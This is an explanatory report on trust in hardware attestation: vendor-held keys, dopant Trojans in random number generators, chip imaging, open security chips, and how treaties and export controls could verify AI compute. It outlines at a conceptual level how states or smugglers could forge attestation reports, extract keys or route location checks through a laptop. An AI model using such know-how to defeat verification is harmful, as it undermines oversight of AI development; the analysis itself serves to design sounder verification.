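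Witnesses can't tell a genuine processor from a counterfeit by looking at it, and a counterfeit could answer the nonce and later sign whatever its maker wanted. Verifiers should therefore require the vendor's certificate as well as the witnesses' record, so that a forger has to defeat both. The work is manageable for a large customer, since one team spending two minutes per chip could register 10,000 chips in about 42 eight-hour days. Each chip could then use its registered key to certify the keys for each new firmware version, so the witnesses wouldn't have to return after every update.

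| Measure | Can the vendor still copy the key? | Can the vendor still certify a fake chip? |
|---|---|---|
| PUF, or fuses filled by the chip itself | No, if the chip is honest and nobody recorded the secret at the factory | Yes |
| Caliptra's field entropy | No, if the owner's bytes stay secret | Yes, except to verifiers who use the owner's list |
| OpenTitan's owner identity | No, if the creator's firmware generates the owner's secret honestly | Yes, except to verifiers who use the owner's CA |
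| Witnesses register the factory key | Yes, if the vendor kept the secret | Not without the witnesses, if verifiers require their record |
| Witnesses register a new key | No, if at least one contribution stays secret | Not without the witnesses, if verifiers require their record |

Every "no" in the middle column assumes that the chip's design does what the manufacturer says it does. The published certificate chains for Intel's and AMD's server processors don't provide for a key made with randomness from the owner, so buyers of those chips can't yet choose the stronger options.

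### Checking a random number generator

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described the best-known example for random number generators in 2013. It changes only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that a factory adds to silicon to control how each transistor behaves, so it adds no components or wires. The researchers showed that changing some transistors in an Intel generator this way could fix most of its internal state at values known to the attacker.

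An attacker could fix values in the random number generator so that as few as 32 bits remained unknown. Someone who knew the fixed values would then need to try only about four billion possibilities to find a key. The generator encrypts its state before producing any output, so the numbers still passed standard statistical tests, and the attacker could choose the fixed values so that the chip also passed its built-in self-test. The researchers worked from Intel's published design and did not manufacture a sabotaged processor.

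A public log might expose a crude version of this Trojan. If every chip picked its key from the same 2^32 possibilities, 100,000 chips would have about a 69 per cent chance of producing at least one duplicate public key. Parsovs found Estonia's faulty identity cards by searching for duplicates. A more careful attacker would avoid duplicates by mixing each chip's serial number into its key.

A better approach is to make the generator's honesty matter less. The owner can contribute a random number to the key and check that the chip used it. Suppose that a public key is 2 raised to the power of the private key, keeping the remainder after division by 101:

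1. The chip picks 22 and sends the owner 2^22, which leaves 77.
2. The owner picks 15 and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip adds the two numbers to get its private key, 37, and announces its public key, 2^37, which leaves 55.
4. The owner calculates 2^15, which leaves 44, and multiplies it by 77. The result is 3,388, which leaves 55, so the chip must have used the owner's number.

The owner never learns the private key, and neither does a designer who could predict the chip's 22 but didn't see the owner's 15. Dauterman and colleagues used this kind of check in True2F, a 2019 design for login tokens. The check doesn't work with Caliptra's derivation, because the chip hashes the owner's bytes together with its secret. The owner can see that the public key has changed but can't check whether the chip calculated it correctly.

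Even a well-made key can leak later through the random numbers in ECDSA signatures, as TEE.fail demonstrated. A malicious chip could use numbers its designer can predict, so every attestation report would reveal the key to the designer but look normal to everyone else. True2F also has the token choose these numbers jointly with the user's computer. An attestation scheme could do the same with a trusted device next to the chip, but this would require changing how current processors sign.

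### Looking inside the chip

The remaining option is to inspect the circuits. A laboratory can open a chip, remove its layers and photograph each one with an electron microscope. In 2023 researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions compared such images with design files for four chips, after secretly altering the files in 40 places. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. The institute is still working on ways to detect tampering by opening chips, according to Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?*

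Opening a chip destroys it, so the buyer has to infer from a sample whether the others have been tampered with. Sampling works well for detecting a change to the design, which would appear in every chip, but poorly for detecting a few sabotaged chips sent to one customer. Finding a dopant Trojan also means destroying the chip, according to *Trustless TEE update. August 24*. It describes X-ray imaging as the most powerful non-destructive method, but very slow and expensive.

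Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to short-wave infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a suitably packaged chip. A method called IRIS does this without removing the chip from its circuit board. It can reveal a large addition, such as a hidden block of memory, but not individual transistors. At a resolution of one micrometre, the smallest visible detail covers roughly 15 transistors on a 22-nanometre chip and about 200 on a 3-nanometre one. Researchers hope to combine imaging with electrical tests that would force a Trojan to be large enough to see.

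An inspector also needs the chip's layout files, which show where every shape belongs, to compare with the images. According to the same update, many supposedly open projects leave these files out and publish only the code that describes the chip's logic. Images don't show who holds the chip's key, but if witnesses inspected the chip and registered its public key during the same visit, they could connect that key to a circuit they had seen.

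### Open chips in late 2026

Buyers can already get open security chips. Posch (2026) describes one in *Baochip-1x*, a mostly open 22-nanometre processor that the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang had made for people who want to account for every transistor. Its logic source code is public. According to Vedhathiri, in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip*, the chip was in the badge for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, and people could examine it by shining infrared light through it.

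OpenTitan's first standalone chip design, Earl Grey, is in mass production. In *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, lowRISC says it expects design work on the chip's successor to continue into the first half of 2027. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has agreed to test how well OpenTitan's chips resist physical attacks, as it announced in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. In May, the standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) launched Pavona, a collection of open security designs. It includes two reference designs that have gone to manufacture, one of them for TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

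Companies that call a chip "open" may publish less about it than buyers expect. The Czech company Tropic Square advertises TROPIC01, a security chip with a PUF, as auditable. CNX Software's *Tropic Square TROPIC01 is an auditable, open architecture, tamper-proof RISC-V secure element* (2025) reports that its reviewer found the firmware and development tools but could not find the chip design.

All these designs are for small security chips or blocks, not complete server processors. An open block inside a closed processor could protect its key perfectly and still sign a false measurement supplied by the rest of the chip. According to Flashbots' *About the Trustless TEEs category*, no available TEE can assure its users that the hardware contains no Trojan.

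The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build a chip whose keys the manufacturer never knew. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) sets out much of the research agenda, including open designs, microscope imaging, physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and a blockchain record of chips that have passed inspection. That record would spread the power to certify among more people, but someone would still have to inspect the chips and enter the results honestly.

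Performance is a serious obstacle. The August 2024 update gives rough, unchecked estimates that removing speculative execution, a common source of leaks, would make a processor ten times slower, and removing its caches 200 times slower. Using an older, more open manufacturing process would make it another 100 to 1,000 times slower. These changes together could make it about two million times slower than a current processor. The researchers therefore leaned towards a small secure chip to handle keys and a few sensitive tasks, leaving the heavy computing to faster hardware.

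The work is still at an early stage. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported in 2026 that researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium and the SIMPLE-Crypto association were developing a PUF-based signing chip in a four-year programme. An effort to build a complete new TEE, led by the company Fabric Cryptography, still needed a feasibility study before construction could begin.

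## Attestation between states that do not trust each other's chipmakers

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would each want evidence that the others were complying. Chips are a natural place to look, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. A chip could also sign a statement that its owner had obeyed a rule, without revealing the owner's model or data.

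According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a country has accurately described the computing it declares and that it isn't hiding a large amount of other computing. Attestation could help with both tasks, if the country under inspection can't forge it.

### What a treaty would ask chips to sign

Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that boot only approved system software. That software monitors each job and signs a certificate linking the finished model to the code and data that produced it. Inspectors could then test the model inside a TEE without seeing its contents. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic.

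An owner could still run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. To make the deletion detectable, each chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up, and sign the count when an inspector sends a nonce. If a chip reports 412 certificates and its owner hands over 411, one is missing.

Other rules would limit how much computation goes into a model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how chips could count it together. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running total and sent it with its result, A would add the 3,000 it received from B to its own 2,000 and report 5,000.

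Each chip therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. When a chip receives data with another chip's log, it keeps the higher of the two logs' figures for each entry. A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

An owner might stop a training run just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose a delay of about three months before a chip could use large amounts of unexplained data. With a limit of 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 this way would take more than two years.

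Someone with the chip's signing key could avoid all this by writing a false count and signing it.

### A state as the adversary

Gloria Z points out that the adversary in a treaty is a state, not a dishonest cloud operator, and may have large intelligence agencies, physical access to the data centres and influence over the chipmakers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes that a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. They can rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment and try it on monitored machines only once it works reliably.

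States may also help design the equipment that will monitor them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could argue for a protective case it already knows how to defeat with a particular laser, and that reviewers might never notice.

A state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to stay in it, so it has to avoid getting caught. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, because one mistake can expose the whole effort. If a cheat runs a 5 per cent risk of detection each week, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors can tell cheating from a fault. The risk of being caught is much lower if the state can blame every failed check on a software bug.

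### The same treaty seen from both sides

Suppose the United States and China each declare 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, installed eight to a server alongside Intel processors. They sign a treaty promising not to train any model with more than 10^24 operations. Every hour, each server sends the other country a signed report of what it is running. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the limit in under 12 days. Either country could therefore break the treaty with 125 servers, or 1 per cent of its total.

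The United States could forge the hourly reports with Intel's help. If the servers' owner registered them directly with Intel, Intel has their keys. An ordinary computer could then use copies of those keys to sign the reports while the 125 servers trained the forbidden model. A public log of certificates wouldn't reveal that the keys had been copied. Forging reports for 10,000 servers would take little more work. It is legally uncertain whether the government could compel Intel to help, but Intel might do so voluntarily against a rival state.

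China cannot compel Intel to hand over keys, but it has physical access to the servers. TEE.fail extracted a key in 15 minutes. At that rate, one technician could extract 125 keys in about 31 hours. This takes more work than asking Intel for the keys, but a state could easily do it.

The two countries are therefore closer in their ability to lie about their own machines than the certificate chain suggests. They differ much more in what they can do to each other.

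| Action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Forge reports from its own servers | Yes, with Intel's help | Yes, by attacking each server |
| Forge reports from the other country's servers | Yes, with Intel's help | Only by reaching those servers or breaking into Intel |
| Make the other country's servers fail verification | Yes, if Intel revokes their certificates | No |

The United States could use Intel's records to sign a false report that a Chinese server was working on a forbidden model, and China would struggle to disprove it. China could also dismiss a genuine report of its own violation as an American forgery, so a valid signature wouldn't settle a dispute between the two governments.

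The remedies differ too. Guards and cameras around Chinese servers would reassure the Americans by making key extraction hard to hide. The same measures in American data centres would not address the risk from keys held in Intel's offices, so China would also need evidence from a root of trust outside American control, such as a signature from a Chinese device attached to each American server.

Both countries could also cheat more easily without forging anything. Gloria Z notes that a report covers one confidential virtual machine, while the hypervisor on the same server can start a second that the first can't see. The first machine's report that it is running approved software would be true, but it would not cover the second. Even with perfect signatures, a treaty would fail unless inspectors accounted for the whole chip, for example by comparing its power use with the declared work.

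### How four proposals treat the vendor's root

Gloria Z's approach keeps the vendor's root. An auditor would make much the same checks as a private chat app makes today, on hardware that companies already sell, so it is the cheapest of the four proposals and the quickest to start. It also protects privacy well, since the auditor examines the software and never sees users' conversations.

It leaves the Chinese side of the example unsolved. Gloria Z says her biggest question is the vendors' power to generate and certify keys, and she thinks depending only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. She hopes commercial demand will pay for better security and more open hardware. But she concedes that companies gain little from resisting extreme adversaries, so the market may stop improving TEEs well before they could satisfy a rival state.

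**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, or FlexHEG, would move attestation to a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip in a protective case, monitor the chip's work and sign the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for open-source devices that can withstand tampering by states.

Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the vendor's certificates with public lists of the devices' public keys. Each country that monitors the factory would publish its own list, and anyone could compare them. A fake device that one country added to its list would be missing from the other's. Comparing the lists wouldn't show whether someone had copied a device's private key, so the monitors would also have to confirm that each device generated its own key and that nobody extracted it.

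The named parties would also share control of the firmware, and a device would accept an update only if enough of them had signed it. If four of five parties had to sign, neither the United States nor China could change the rules alone, but any two parties could block a security fix.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, for countries that can't agree on a single design. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor couldn't produce a false approval by itself, but it could be used to lock the device by deliberately causing a mismatch. Both blocs would still need to trust the case that protects the comparison, which might be achieved by nesting one bloc's case inside the other's.

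Factory oversight would include sending chips to randomly chosen test sites and examining about one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. With 100 altered devices, it would be about 10 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration, which is difficult if someone has changed only the dopants.

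Aarne and Petrie put the overhead at 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost for one set of protections and 10 per cent for two, but these figures are only illustrative because nobody has built the full system. Time is a more serious obstacle than cost. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for wide use by 2027, but estimated that guarantee processors built into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware. Even if chipmakers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the replacement would finish between roughly 2029 and 2033. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

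Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification reduce the damage if the vendor's root fails, because only one layer relies on security features in the AI chips. Two others use separate devices. One uses network taps to record traffic between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

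For the chip layer, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's firmware-signing key and letting the inspecting country approve system software. This would stop the vendor from using its old key to approve malicious firmware. It wouldn't show whether the vendor had kept copies of the chips' attestation keys, and the revocation would run on vendor-designed hardware. Baker and colleagues recognise secure key generation as a separate problem when the designer is untrusted, but don't offer a complete solution.

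If the chips' security proved inadequate, the owner might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid most of that cost but give less precise results. They could also weaken privacy, because a tap can't analyse encrypted traffic without the key, and Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts traffic by design.

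Governments could start soonest on the three layers that rely on people, although a small, loyal team might keep a secret from all three. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers are also not fully independent, because a government that can order a chipmaker to forge signatures can probably also intimidate whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

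Cankaya's design avoids the vendor's root. He thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His system therefore needs no chip that both countries trust, and never relies on a signing key, a seal or a PUF as the only defence.

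It would work like this:

1. The inspecting country's network taps hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building, and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
2. The inspecting country later picks some hashes at random and demands the matching traffic.
3. The owner feeds that traffic into a sealed room in the data centre, where computers trusted by the owner, the inspecting country and a third party each repeat the declared work.
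4. The room releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

A simple glass splitter copies the light in the optical fibre, so both countries can watch what leaves the taps and the room. An inspector can check a splitter under a microscope, which nobody can do with a processor. The owner recalculates every hash to make sure the taps aren't sending out secrets.

The inspecting country can repeat the work on a fast AI chip even if it distrusts that chip. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer that the owner declared, so the chip can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the declared answer.

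In the two-country example, Intel's keys would no longer help the United States, because China would rely on its own taps and its own computers in the sealed room. To hide work, the Americans would have to get it past the taps through a hidden cable, a radio signal or the power line. Cankaya's scheme therefore needs guards, cameras, shielding and inspections for as long as the system runs.

Privacy also becomes harder to protect, because a rival's computers would handle customers' data and model weights inside the owner's building. Even a few leaked bits could matter, and a malicious computer could leak one by causing a disagreement at a chosen moment. The two countries would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

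Cankaya's goals are for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has yet hardwired the tap's traffic-cleaning function into the kind of simple circuit he recommends. Monitoring a large training run might also require putting the whole cluster behind the taps.

| Proposal | Treatment of the vendor's root | Cost | Privacy | Readiness |
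|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloria Z | Keeps it for now | Low, since companies already sell TEEs | Auditors see software, not conversations | Partly available, but misses undeclared work |
| FlexHEG | Replaces it with jointly monitored devices | Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost | Checks happen on the device | Years away for built-in devices |
| Baker and colleagues | Adds five layers that don't rely on it | Up to $120 billion if chips need replacing | Taps may need unencrypted traffic | Measures involving people first |
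| Cankaya | Avoids it | Goal of under 10 per cent | Rival computers handle secrets on site | Designed for speed, but largely untested |

Cankaya has the best answer to a state that controls the chipmaker, because his proposal relies on machines that each country supplies for itself. It is also the most politically demanding proposal, since a government that would let a rival install computers beside its most valuable models has already accepted a very intrusive treaty. Vendor attestation would suit a looser agreement, in which each side wants some evidence but would not rely on a signature for its security.

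### Checking where a chip is

Location checks have a nearer-term use in US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Aarne and Petrie observe that after the United States tightened its definitions in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the rules. An exporter that could check a chip's location might notice that a GPU sold to Singapore had gone elsewhere.

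Exporters could use the same response-time test that can expose a copied key. At 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply in four milliseconds, whatever signed it is within 400 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, but it could be across the border in Malaysia. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. So the check can show that a chip is near an approved place, but not that it is in a forbidden one.

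As introduced, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks before export. Sellers would also have to report chips they learned had been diverted. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software uses the GPU's confidential computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips. It could help an honest company keep track of its machines, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

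Even a compulsory check would depend on the key staying in the chip. A smuggler who copied a GPU's key could send the GPU to Shenzhen and use a laptop in Singapore to respond to the checks. The smuggler would have to extract a key from each GPU. None of the attacks described earlier obtained a GPU's key, so developing one that did might be too expensive for a criminal gang, but a state that wanted thousands of GPUs could spread the cost over all of them.

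The chipmaker's root is less of a problem here than in a treaty, because Nvidia is an American company and the US government, as the verifier, has no reason to forge evidence for itself. But Nvidia might have a commercial reason to overlook missing chips, and in its own system it both certifies the keys and runs the servers that time the replies. The Commerce Department could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by having independent organisations run the timing servers.

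A location check can look to a foreign buyer like another government's tracking device, as China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 shows. American records from such a check would not settle a dispute with China, because Nvidia could certify a false key for the chip.

Aarne and Petrie propose strengthening location checks by making each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Someone who had copied a chip's key could still get around this by using a laptop in Singapore to pass the check, receive the licence and forward it to the chip in Shenzhen. The issuer could also switch off another country's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the owner's country issues the licences and the inspecting country can watch but not refuse them.

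Random visits to the registered address would catch the laptop trick, because the inspector would find no GPU there. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a chip registry with on-site inspections, and verified destruction of broken chips so that nobody can reuse their identities. They would also register chip factories, since no location check can find a chip that its maker never recorded.
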